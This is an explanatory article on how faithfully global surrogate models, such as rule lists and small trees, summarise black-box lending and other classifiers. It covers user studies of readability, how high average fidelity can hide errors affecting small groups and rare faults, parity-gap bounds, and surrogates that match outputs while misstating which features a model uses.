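Concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination each time than when the rules defined it once and referred to it by name. So shortening the loan rules by introducing the word "strained" may make the surrogate take longer to use, even though it has fewer conditions.

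None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but this may not hold for less careful readers, because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded everyone who failed the practice questions. Careful readers can apparently cope with ten lines by taking longer. The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. In the experiments on length, going from two lines to ten added about nine seconds, while asking what would happen if one fact changed took 14 to 21 seconds longer than asking for a simple recommendation, and more people got it wrong. Rejected applicants usually have this harder kind of question, since they want to know what they would have to change.

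### Predicting the black box

High scores in these tests show that people could follow the rules they were given, not that they understood a black box. Lage and colleagues had no black box, since their rules were the whole system. Lakkaraju and her co-authors had one, but they marked answers against the surrogate's rules. One question asked whether, based on the surrogate, the reader could be "absolutely sure" that a 65-year-old woman is healthy. If the rules gave that output, "yes" was marked correct. But their tuning procedure accepted surrogates that agreed with the black box in as few as 85% of cases, so the reader could not be absolutely sure of the black box's output.

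Bastani and his co-authors checked whether the correct answers about each surrogate were also true of the black box. On four questions about diabetes, the tree gave the right answer about the forest all four times and the rule list three times. For the pole-balancing program, every answer matched. That is encouraging, but the questions were few and concerned groups. The researchers decided whether the forest classifies patients over 41 as high risk by taking the output it gives most often for such patients. If the forest classified 60% of them as high risk, "high risk" would count as correct, even though the forest would classify the other 40% differently.

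*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on how well people can predict a model's output. In the first of four, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment in the test, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

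People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its output most accurately. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result. The weights were the model itself, so their fidelity was 100%, and anyone who did the arithmetic would have predicted perfectly. People without the weights had only the practice examples, which turned out to be more useful than a formula with eight terms. This is the best evidence for keeping summaries small, although it concerns weighted sums rather than rules.

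An experiment on actual surrogates suggests that the best form depends on the black box. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to judge wine quality and whether mushrooms are edible, using six features for each. They explained the networks with a linear model, a decision tree or both, and 340 participants made 27,600 judgements about what the network would output and how to change that output. The linear model helped most with wine, where the features had roughly additive effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not additive. People predicted less accurately with the tree when they had to recall it than when they could see it on the screen. Changing an input to get a different output was harder than predicting an output, as in the experiments with aliens.

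Before the main study, the researchers asked 24 students to think aloud. Some multiplied only the largest weights and dismissed the rest as too small to matter. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only whether each feature counted for or against an output. These readers were using a smaller surrogate than the one on the screen, and nobody had measured the smaller one's fidelity. Under the linear lender from the first section, an applicant with an income of 50,000, debt repayments at 25% of income and one missed payment scores 25 − 20 − 10 = −5 and is rejected. A reader who drops the smallest term gets +5 and expects approval.

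In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how errors in an explanation affect people's predictions. They showed 200 graduates wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a coloured band over the part of the curve that decided the class. For three of the four groups, they shifted the band so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

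With fully correct bands, people predicted 69.0% of the classes correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Average accuracy was 62.5% when the bands were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% correctness was too uncertain to confirm, but the drop at 70% was clear, and by then accuracy was already close to chance. Even with fully correct bands, some participants were highly accurate and others stayed near chance, while at 70% and 55% correctness nobody got more than three quarters right. Some people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

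These percentages measure how well a band lines up within a single case. They are not fidelity figures, so they are not evidence that 85% fidelity is good enough for a global surrogate. But a correct explanation does not guarantee that its reader can predict the model, and that finding does apply to global surrogates.

### Soundness and completeness

Fidelity and coverage have counterparts in research on mental models, which are people's ideas of how a system works. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call an explanation sound to the extent that it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it describes the whole system. Explaining a model through a simpler one reduces soundness, while explaining only part of the model reduces completeness.

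They tested soundness and completeness with a program that recommended songs by pooling 100 decision trees. The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs and said after each one why they thought the program had chosen it. The most sound explanations showed trees from the program itself. For less sound ones, the researchers fitted a single surrogate tree to the program's outputs, or an even simpler tree that tested only one feature. They varied completeness by adding or leaving out other information, such as a chart of the whole process. Each participant's score reflected how many correct and incorrect things they said about the program.

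| Choice of song explained by | Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trees | high | high | three of the four best scores |
| Real trees | high | low | among the worst scores |
| Surrogate tree | medium | medium | mostly low scores |
| One-feature tree | low | high | second-best average, least trust |

Most people given the middle option scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and his co-authors had expected it to be the best compromise. The researchers concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. Sound but incomplete explanations left people with more questions. People who had the real trees spent so much time on them that they looked at the process chart only about half as often as people who had the one-feature tree.

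The music study is only a weak reason to keep the default rule in the loan surrogate. Dropping the rule would make the surrogate sounder but less complete. However, completeness in the study mostly meant more kinds of information about the program, and a default rule adds very little. "Everyone else: approve" gives an output for 300 more people without describing how the black box reaches it. The study also had only four or five people in each group, so its results are better treated as a reason to run larger tests than as a design rule.

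### Noticing where the summary fails

Kulesza and his co-authors also asked participants how accurate and how complete the explanations were. People rated the two nearly the same, with an average difference of 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. The group with the one-feature tree had inaccurate but complete explanations, yet rated them as slightly more accurate than complete. They sensed that something was wrong, and one participant could not understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanation. But they could not tell whether the explanation was false or had left something out. Every participant in the study also assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a sheet listing the features it used.

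Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors ended their apartment test with a one-bedroom apartment that had three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the weights could have spotted this, yet they corrected the price less than those who could not see them. This was an error in the model rather than in a summary of it, but readers of a summary also need to notice cases that the formula handles badly. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment with 800 people, they added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights largely disappeared. A lender could attach a similar warning to every applicant covered only by the default rule, though nobody has tested whether this would help.

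People do not seem to slow down when an explanation is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants who judged clinical cases with AI advice took longer as the explanations became more complex, from 36.0 seconds with no explanation to 43.1 seconds with text and images combined. Their speed did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect explanations. Explanations can also lead people away from a correct prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes people who correctly predicted a language model's answer, then read its explanation and relied too heavily on a plausible detail that did not determine the answer.

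Readers also can't rely on their own sense of having understood, especially when an explanation is flawed and a warning would be most useful. In the experiment with curves, Baer and colleagues found that how well people predicted the AI was related to their ratings of the explanations only when the explanations were fully correct.

The obvious remedy is to show the fidelity next to the rules. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) describes a display that shows the fidelity of a whole surrogate tree and of each node, and lets users cut the tree back to a chosen fidelity with a slider. On credit data, a tree with 101 nodes matched a neural network in 94.2% of cases, and reaching 99.9% took 319 nodes. Five users with machine learning experience tried the display. All of them answered the practice questions about the rules correctly, and two spent almost an hour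 exploring the credit model. But no comparison group worked without the fidelity figures, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the figures changed anyone's conclusions.

A proper test would give two groups the same loan rules but tell only one of them that the rules match the black box for 95% of applicants overall and 90% under the default. Both groups would then predict individual decisions and say how sure they are. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published, even in 2025 or 2026. Baer and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied their form, but neither study compared readers with and without a fidelity figure.

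## How high average fidelity hides what happens to small groups and in rare cases

The loan surrogate has a fidelity of 95%, but all 50 of its disagreements with the black box involve applicants in group B. The black box rejects these applicants and the surrogate approves them, 20 under one of its two approving rules and 30 under the default. The 95% figure would describe both groups about equally well if the disagreements were spread randomly among applicants, but a reader can't tell from the figure alone whether they are.

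| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Black box approves | 480 (60%) | 70 (35%) | 550 (55%) |
| Surrogate approves | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Disagreements | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Fidelity | 100% | 75% | 95% |

The last row gives group fidelity, the fidelity computed separately for each group. Weighting the two figures by group size gives an overall fidelity of 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%. The surrogate disagrees with the model on a quarter of group B, but this lowers the average by only five points because group B makes up only 20% of the cases.

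The effect on the parity gap is much larger. The surrogate approves 60% of each group, so it does not reproduce the black box's gap of 25 percentage points. An auditor who had only the rule list would conclude that the lender approves both groups at the same rate.

If she had the black box's decisions and knew each applicant's group, she could count the approvals herself and would not need the surrogate. The risk is to readers who receive only the rules and the overall fidelity. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) point out in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* that people who rely on explanations may lack the information to check the black box. The paper proposes that a surrogate preserves group fairness if its parity gap, or another such measure, is within a small tolerance of the black box's. The loan surrogate would fail at any tolerance below 25 points.

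### How an honest surrogate ends up this way

An honest surrogate is one whose designer wants only high fidelity and small size. The fitting algorithm gives every applicant equal weight, so when a small model can't match the black box for everyone, matching it for the larger group usually gives higher average fidelity.

Dai and colleagues give an example of a black box that gives a positive output to members of the larger of two groups when a certain feature exceeds 5, and to members of the smaller group, 27% of the population, when it exceeds 6. LIME, the method based on local linear models, found a boundary close to 5 for everyone.

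The same thing happens to a global surrogate with a single cut-off. If 27 of 100 people with values between 5 and 6 belong to the smaller group, the black box rejects those 27 and approves the other 73. A surrogate with a cut-off of 6 gets the 73 wrong, a cut-off of 5 gets the 27 wrong, and a cut-off of 5.5 gets about 50 wrong. The most faithful surrogate therefore uses the larger group's cut-off of 5, and its only mistakes are approving people in the smaller group whom the black box rejects.

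A decision tree could avoid the problem by splitting on group membership first, and Dai and her co-authors suggest that shallow trees might do better than linear models here. But the extra split makes the surrogate larger, and designers often leave sex and race out of their models. The black box may not use them either. The lender's model might instead give lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes where most of group B live. A surrogate without a postcode rule would then predict approval for many of those applicants because of their income or years with one employer.

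### How large a gap fidelity can hide

Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the shares of each group on which the surrogate and the black box disagree. One disagreement changes the number of approvals in its group by one, so the surrogate's approval rate for group A can differ from the black box's by at most $d_A$, and likewise for group B. The parity gap is the difference between the two rates, and therefore

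$$|\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}} - \text{gap}_{\text{black box}}| \le d_A + d_B.$$

A reader who knows only the overall fidelity $F$ and the smaller group's share of the population, $s$, can still work out a limit. The overall disagreement $1 - F$ is the average of $d_A$ and $d_B$ weighted by group size. Both weights are at least $s$, so $1 - F$ is at least $s(d_A + d_B)$, which gives

$$|\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}} - \text{gap}_{\text{black box}}| \le \frac{1 - F}{s}.$$

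In the loan example, the limit is 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. The loan surrogate reaches this limit, so no surrogate with the same fidelity could be more misleading about the gap. The next table gives the limit for other cases in percentage points.

| Smaller group's share | Fidelity 95% | Fidelity 98% | Fidelity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 | 10 |
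| 5% | 100 | 40 | 20 |

A surrogate with high overall fidelity can therefore be inaccurate for a small group. A fifth rule for the 30 people whom the default wrongly approves would bring fidelity to 98%, but the surrogate would approve 90 members of group B, or 45%, and show a gap of 15 points instead of the black box's 25.

The limit applies in both directions, since a surrogate can also exaggerate a gap. Within that limit, the difference between the surrogate's gap and the black box's depends on the direction of the surrogate's mistakes in each group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved an exact version of this relationship in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. Each applicant scores +1 if the surrogate approves them but the black box rejects them, −1 if the surrogate rejects them but the black box approves them, and 0 if the two agree. The surrogate's gap minus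 the black box's gap equals the average score in group A minus the average score in group B. For the loan surrogate, that is 0 − 50/200, or −25 percentage points.

Wrong approvals and wrong rejections within a group cancel out in this score, though both lower fidelity. The table compares the loan surrogate, in the first row, with four other surrogates that also disagree with the black box on 50 applicants.

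| Disagreements | Fidelity for A | Fidelity for B | Surrogate's parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong approvals in B | 100% | 75% | 0 points |
| 25 wrong approvals and 25 wrong rejections in B | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 50 wrong rejections in B | 100% | 75% | 50 points |
| 40 wrong rejections in A, 10 wrong approvals in B | 95% | 95% | 15 points |
| 20 of each kind in A, 5 of each kind in B | 95% | 95% | 25 points |

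The second surrogate is unreliable for individuals in group B, but its approval gap is correct. The fourth has the same fidelity in both groups but understates the gap by 10 points, because its mistakes lower one group's approval rate and raise the other's. With 95% fidelity in each group, however, the gap can be wrong by at most 5 + 5 = 10 points, compared with 25 when only the overall figure is known.

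### When mistakes fall evenly on both groups

A surrogate tends to understate the gap even if it treats the two groups alike. Let $t$ be its true-positive rate, the share of the black box's approvals that it also approves, and $u$ its false-positive rate, the share of the black box's rejections that it approves. Both are measured against the black box, so they don't depend on who repays. If the black box approves a share $p$ of a group, the surrogate approves

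$$tp + u(1 - p) = u + (t - u)p.$$

Suppose $t$ and $u$ are the same in both groups. When we subtract one group's approval rate from the other's, the first $u$ cancels, leaving

$$\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}} = (t - u) \times \text{gap}_{\text{black box}}.$$

With $t = 0.95$ and $u = 0.05$, the surrogate approves 59% of group A and 36.5% of group B, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 22.5. Wrong rejections lower group A's approval rate more because it was higher to begin with, and wrong approvals raise group B's rate more because it was lower, so both kinds of mistake narrow the gap.

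At 95% fidelity this effect is small, but it grows as fidelity falls. If $t$ is 0.85 and $u$ is 0.15, which gives a fidelity of 85%, the gap shrinks to 17.5 points. In the extreme case, a surrogate with no rules approves everyone by default, so both its rates are 1 and its gap is zero.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same effect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* warns that misclassification usually makes an effect look smaller when it is equally likely in both groups of a study. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* illustrates this with a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others respond. If the measure of response had the rates of 0.95 and 0.05 used above, the observed difference would be 36 percentage points instead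 of 40.

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, derived the shrinkage factor as part of a broader argument about fairwashing, which means presenting an unfair black box through a surrogate that looks fairer than it is. They start from a formula that lets the rates differ between the groups. With $p_A$ for the black box's approval rate in group A, it is

$$\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}} = (t_B - u_B)\,\text{gap}_{\text{black box}} + (t_A - t_B)\,p_A + (u_A - u_B)(1 - p_A).$$

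The loan surrogate approves everyone the black box approves, so $t_A$ and $t_B$ are both 1. It makes no mistakes in group A, so $u_A$ is 0, but it approves 50 of the 130 people in group B the black box rejects, so $u_B$ is about 0.385. The first term is then 15.4 points, the second is zero and the third is −15.4 points, so the gap is zero.

If the rates are equal in both groups, the last two terms vanish, and the surrogate understates the gap by $(1 + u - t)$ times its true size. Shamsabadi and his co-authors note that this factor is positive except in trivial cases, and conclude that some understatement is unavoidable when a surrogate is used to explain a black box with a parity gap.

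That conclusion is too strong. With an exact surrogate, $t$ is 1, $u$ is 0 and the gap does not shrink. An imperfect surrogate can also reproduce the gap exactly if its error rates differ between the groups in a way that offsets the shrinkage. The surrogate in the last row of the table above does this, with true-positive rates of 95.8% in group A and 92.9% in group B, and false-positive rates of 6.3% and 3.8%. These differences add back the 2.7 points that the first term of the formula takes away. They arise because each group has as many wrong approvals as wrong rejections, which an honest designer could aim for.

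The argument also assumes that the surrogate does not exaggerate the gap, because a company would have no reason to use one that did. This makes sense in a study of dishonest companies. But an honest designer might keep a rule that rejects people on low incomes and drop a smaller rule that approves those with a long record of repaying loans. If most of the people that smaller rule approves belong to group B, the surrogate makes the lender look less fair than it is.

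An imperfect surrogate understates the gap between two groups if its error rates are the same in both. Shamsabadi and colleagues accept that this can happen unintentionally when fidelity is imperfect, so they test for deliberate manipulation by comparing the two groups' error rates.

### What researchers have measured

The worst case in the loan example is possible, but honest surrogates have usually done much better in experiments. The most direct evidence comes from Balagopalan and colleagues, who trained neural networks and logistic regression models on four datasets. They fitted two kinds of global surrogate to each model, a small decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. None of the models used people's sex or race. The table shows the results for trees that imitated neural networks, in percentage points.

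| Data and groups | Network's parity gap | Difference in fidelity between groups | Error in the surrogate's parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 48,842 adults, by sex | 16.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Bar exam results of 20,427 law students, by race | 13.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Deaths among 21,139 intensive-care patients, by sex | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending by 6,150 defendants, by race | 21.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

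The last column gives the difference between the groups' average errors, which by the theorem equals the surrogate's error in the parity gap. The law school data have five racial groups, so the differences for that dataset are averages over all pairs of groups.

For income and reoffending, the surrogates misstated a large gap only slightly. The law school tree was off by about a third of the network's gap, and its fidelity for the worst-served group was 11.5 points below the average. For the additive model of the same network, that shortfall in fidelity was 13.5 points. For the intensive-care patients, the error was almost as large as the gap, so the surrogate might have shown nearly no gap or one nearly twice as large. We can't tell which, because the published figures are absolute differences.

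Comparing fidelity alone would have missed some of these errors. For the tree that imitated a logistic regression model on the reoffending data, the groups' fidelity differed by only 0.1 points, but their average errors differed by 1.2.

The minority had the lowest fidelity in 6 of the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and global surrogate, and the majority had the lowest in 7. In the other 3, all from the law school data, a group of intermediate size had the lowest. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), cites earlier work for the claim that minorities systematically get worse explanations. The results here don't support that as a general rule. Mistakes can lower a small group's fidelity the most, but which groups the surrogate gets wrong depends on where the black box's decisions are hard to imitate.

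Balagopalan and her co-authors found that trees that used fewer features sometimes had wider fidelity gaps between groups, so their main figures may understate the gaps for the very short summaries that people find easiest to read. They also tried to narrow the gaps by repeating cases from smaller groups until all groups were the same size in the tree's training data. This did not help consistently, and it made the gap much wider for one of the intensive-care models. Making the black box itself fairer worked better in one case. After they reduced the law school network's parity gap from 14 to 9 points, the tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8.

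To estimate the practical harm, they simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation. They assumed that when the prediction is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% of the time with a poor one. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the quality of decisions, and with 60,000 applicants a year, over 200 would get a wrong decision as a result. The assumed drop is less than three points, so even if 15% more of one group got poor explanations, only about 0.4% more of its correctly predicted applicants would get wrong decisions. The 92.8% figure comes from an experiment on beer reviews and the researchers chose the 90% figure themselves, so the simulation is weak evidence about real admissions.

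### Evidence from local explanations and newer work

Studies of local explanations also find differences between groups. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six local methods on German credit records, student grades and the COMPAS data on US defendants. They measured fidelity by slightly changing the features that an explanation ranked as less important and checking whether the model's output changed. The groups differed significantly in 11 of 36 such tests, 7 of which involved neural networks. Across all their measures of quality, the groups differed significantly in only 30 of 162 tests. Chance alone would produce about eight such results at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the differences are probably real.

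In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes by applying LIME to models trained on simulated data. Having few members of a group in the training data had little effect. When group membership was not an input to the network, the difference in fidelity was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the data. The difference depended most on whether the same input predicted different outcomes in the two groups. In the most extreme version, it reached 27.6 points for a neural network. On real income data it was between 4.6 and 7.8 points. This fits the example with two cut-offs, where a simple model also fails to represent a difference between the groups. It may also explain why adding more cases from small groups helps so little.

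Researchers have recently extended this work to text. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) reports that explanations differ in faithfulness between male and female inputs, using data that include pairs of sentences identical except for words such as "she" and "he". *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) traces differences in the faithfulness of explanations written by language models to mistakes triggered by certain feature values, not by group membership itself. Those values were more common in some groups than in others. The lender's postcode penalty would produce differences between groups in the same way.

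A surrogate may also need a lot of data before it reflects group differences. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to imitate a classifier based on HateBERT, a language model for detecting abusive text. The surrogate needed about 500 to 750 queries before its estimate of the classifier's performance gap between groups came close to the true figure. The researchers decided not to use the surrogate to guide their audit.

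### Rare faults

The arithmetic works for any part of the population, including people who have nothing in common except that they trigger the same fault. If a subgroup makes up a share $s$ of all cases, its fidelity is at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - F}{s}.$$

The lowest possible fidelity for group B is 75%, which is also its actual fidelity. For a subgroup that makes up 5% of applicants, the lowest possible fidelity is zero, so a surrogate with 95% overall fidelity could disagree with the model on every one of them. For a subgroup that makes up 0.5%, overall fidelity would have to exceed 99.5% to guarantee that the surrogate agrees with the model on even one member.

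Suppose the lender's black box has a software fault that makes it reject anyone who leaves the employer's postcode blank. The fault affects 5 of the 1,000 applicants, all among the 20 whom the surrogate approves but the black box rejects. A new rule at the top of the surrogate's list, "if the employer's postcode is blank, reject", would describe the fault exactly but raise fidelity only from 95% to 95.5%.

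The size penalty, $\lambda$, determines whether the rule is worth including. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents CORELS, a rule-list solver in which a $\lambda$ of 0.01 penalizes each rule as much as disagreement on 1% of cases, or 10 applicants here. The postcode rule corrects 5, so adding it makes the score worse.

This holds whatever other rules are in the list. The paper proves that every rule in an optimal list must correctly decide at least a share $\lambda$ of the cases. At $\lambda = 0.01$, no optimal list can contain a rule for a fault that affects 0.5% of inputs. As the designer raises the penalty $\lambda$ from zero, the postcode rule drops out as soon as $\lambda$ passes 0.005, while a separate rule that corrects 30 disagreements can stay until 0.03. A rule can't correct more disagreements than there are people it applies to, so rules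 for the rarest cases are usually the first to drop out.

Other algorithms can exclude such a rule even earlier. With the 1% minimum used in the MUSE experiments, a blank postcode would not have been a candidate condition.

The data may also contain no applicants affected by the fault. If the fault affects 0.5% of applicants, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of including none of them ($0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$). The surrogate's measured fidelity would then be the same with or without the postcode rule.

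A summary is short partly because it leaves out rare cases, and this does little harm to a reader who wants to know how the lender treats most people. But the fidelity formula counts every disagreement equally, however serious it is. If the lender handles a million applications a year, the fault wrongly rejects 5,000 people, and a surrogate that omits it can still have a fidelity of 99.5%. A designer could give some disagreements more weight. If each person with a blank postcode counted ten times, the rule would be worth 50 disagreements, easily enough to justify including it. However, the designer would already have to suspect that blank postcodes cause trouble to choose that weight.

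## How a surrogate can match the outputs and give the wrong reasons

A surrogate with 100% fidelity gives each applicant in the test the same output as the black box, so it cannot distort a parity gap or miss a fault among them. Its rules can still misstate why the black box gives those outputs, because fidelity compares only outputs, and two models can produce identical outputs while relying on different information.

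Another lender might have a black box that rejects everyone in group B and approves everyone in group A. In its data, all of group B live north of a river and all of group A live south of it. The rule "if the applicant lives north of the river, reject" has perfect fidelity. An auditor who read the rule might ask about flood risk or house prices, but she would not learn that the model uses group membership.

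### Two features that always agree

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) formalized this problem. They define desired features as those that readers expect a model to use, such as repayment history, and prohibited features as those it should not use, such as race. Readers are indifferent to the rest. A model is acceptable if it uses the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. They assume that a reader will trust a black box if its surrogate is acceptable and has high enough fidelity. They call the surrogate potentially misleading if seeing the black box itself would change the reader's verdict.

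Their Theorem 3.1 is that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. The proof is an example with a desired feature $x_1$ and a prohibited feature $x_2$, which are equal in every case that occurs. The black box $f$ and the surrogate $g$ are

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_2 \ge 0], \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0].$$

Since $x_1 = x_2$, either both conditions hold or both fail, so the two models always agree. Yet the black box uses only the prohibited feature, while the surrogate uses only the desired one. The true outcome is also 1 exactly when $x_2 \ge 0$, so both models are always right, and comparing their predictions with true outcomes would not reveal the difference either.

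The two formulas differ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, but the data contain no such case, and perfect fidelity in the theorem means agreement only on cases that occur. An exact surrogate, such as a single tree that reproduces a random forest for every possible input, cannot have this fault. If changing $x_2$ alone changes the black box's output, it must change the exact surrogate's output too. Surrogates required to agree exactly only on inputs resembling the data, like those in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, can still have this fault, because the requirement leaves out the inputs on which $f$ and $g$ differ.

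### When other features give the prohibited one away

In real data, the other features rarely reveal the prohibited one perfectly, so Theorem 3.2 covers the situation where they almost do. Let $L(a, b)$ be the share of cases on which models $a$ and $b$ disagree, so a surrogate's fidelity is $1 - L(g, f)$. The theorem involves five models.

| Symbol | Model |
|---|---|
| $f$ | The black box, which uses prohibited features |
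| $g$ | The most faithful readable surrogate for $f$ |
| $f_+$ | The acceptable complex model that comes closest to $f$ |
| $g'$ | The most faithful readable surrogate for $f_+$ |
| $g_+$ | The most faithful surrogate for $f_+$ that is both readable and acceptable |

Two quantities connect them. The restriction error,

$$\varepsilon_R = L(f_+, f),$$

is the share of outputs that change when a complex model has to do without the prohibited features. It is near zero if the model can reconstruct them from the others. The acceptable relative error,

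$$\varepsilon_A = L(g_+, f_+) - L(g', f_+),$$

is the extra disagreement that comes from insisting on an acceptable surrogate. It cannot be negative, because $g'$ is the best of all the readable models and $g_+$ is the best of only some of them. The result is

$$L(g_+, f) \le L(g, f) + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A.$$

If the right-hand side is within the disagreement that a reader tolerates, then $g_+$ is potentially misleading.

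The proof uses the triangle inequality, $L(a, b) \le L(a, c) + L(c, b)$. This holds because if $a$ and $b$ give an applicant different outputs, $c$ must differ from at least one of them. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
L(g_+, f) &\le L(g_+, f_+) + \varepsilon_R \\
&= L(g', f_+) + \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_R \\
&\le L(g, f_+) + \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_R \\
&\le L(g, f) + \varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_R.
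\end{aligned}$$

The first and last steps apply the triangle inequality, the second applies the definition of $\varepsilon_A$, and the third holds because no readable model is closer to $f_+$ than $g'$. (The printed version subtracts the two parts of $\varepsilon_A$ in the wrong order and describes $g'$ as maximizing error, but its final bound is correct.)

For example, the best readable surrogate for a lender's model might have 95% fidelity. If a complex model without access to group membership reproduces 98% of the black box's outputs, $\varepsilon_R$ is 0.02. If requiring the surrogate to be acceptable lowers fidelity by one more percentage point, $\varepsilon_A$ is 0.01. Then some acceptable surrogate disagrees with the black box on at most 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 10% of applicants. A reader who accepts 90% fidelity would have no reason to reject it.

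Lakkaraju and Bastani expect $\varepsilon_A$ to be small, because a surrogate for a model that ignores race should not need to mention race. This is less certain for very short surrogates. If reconstructing group membership takes a long combination of postcode, school and occupation, a surrogate limited to four rules may lose a lot of fidelity by not naming the group.

The theorem shows that such a surrogate exists, but not that an algorithm will return it if it wasn't designed to mislead. But if designers leave race out of the surrogate's features, perhaps with good intentions, their algorithm can return only surrogates that don't mention race. In the paper's experiment, surrogates without race and gender matched the black box's outputs in over 97% of test cases, even though the black box used both. Most of the law students who saw these surrogates trusted the black box.

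### When the correlation breaks

A surrogate that uses the wrong feature is faithful only as long as the two features stay together. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, return to the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$ and let the correlation disappear in new data. If both features follow a standard bell curve and have correlation $\rho$, the share of cases in which they have the same sign, and hence the surrogate's fidelity, is

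$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}.$$

| Correlation between the features | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0 | 50% |

Neither model has changed, but when the features are independent, the surrogate matches the original model's outputs no better than chance. The rule about the river would fail in the same way if the lender opened a branch in a city where both groups live on both banks.

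Lakkaraju and her co-authors tested surrogates under real changes in the data. They used records of 31,000 US defendants from two states, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two California counties. In each case, they built surrogates for a neural network using data from one place, then measured fidelity on data from the other. The table shows results for MUSE and their own method, ROPE, with fidelity on the original place's data followed by fidelity on the other's.

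| Data | MUSE | ROPE, one decision set | ROPE, one set per subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% → 59% | 64% → 61% | 82% → 77% |
| School graduation | 66% → 51% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 71% |
| Diabetes | 79% → 61% | 73% → 69% | 84% → 78% |

MUSE lost 15 to 18 percentage points, or 21% to 23% of its original fidelity. Broken correlations account for only part of this drop. The first figure in each pair comes from the cases used to fit the surrogate, so overfitting also contributes, and the two places may differ in other ways. But in a separate test on artificial data, where only the correlations changed, MUSE again lost the most fidelity, while ROPE lost less than 10%.

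ROPE fits the surrogate to the worst of many small changes in the inputs:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(g(x + \delta), f(x + \delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to a few features, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\ell$ measures disagreement. In the two-feature example, moving $x_2$ across zero while keeping $x_1$ fixed changes the black box's output but not the surrogate's, so the faulty surrogate scores badly. For numerical outputs, the paper proves a guarantee that ordinary fidelity does not provide. If the average worst-case error is at most $\varepsilon$, then a small change in any single feature moves the surrogate and the black box by amounts that differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average.

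This protection can reduce fidelity on the original data. A single ROPE decision set was 11 points less faithful than MUSE on the original bail data and only two points more faithful on the new data. Fitting a set for each subgroup gave better results on both datasets.

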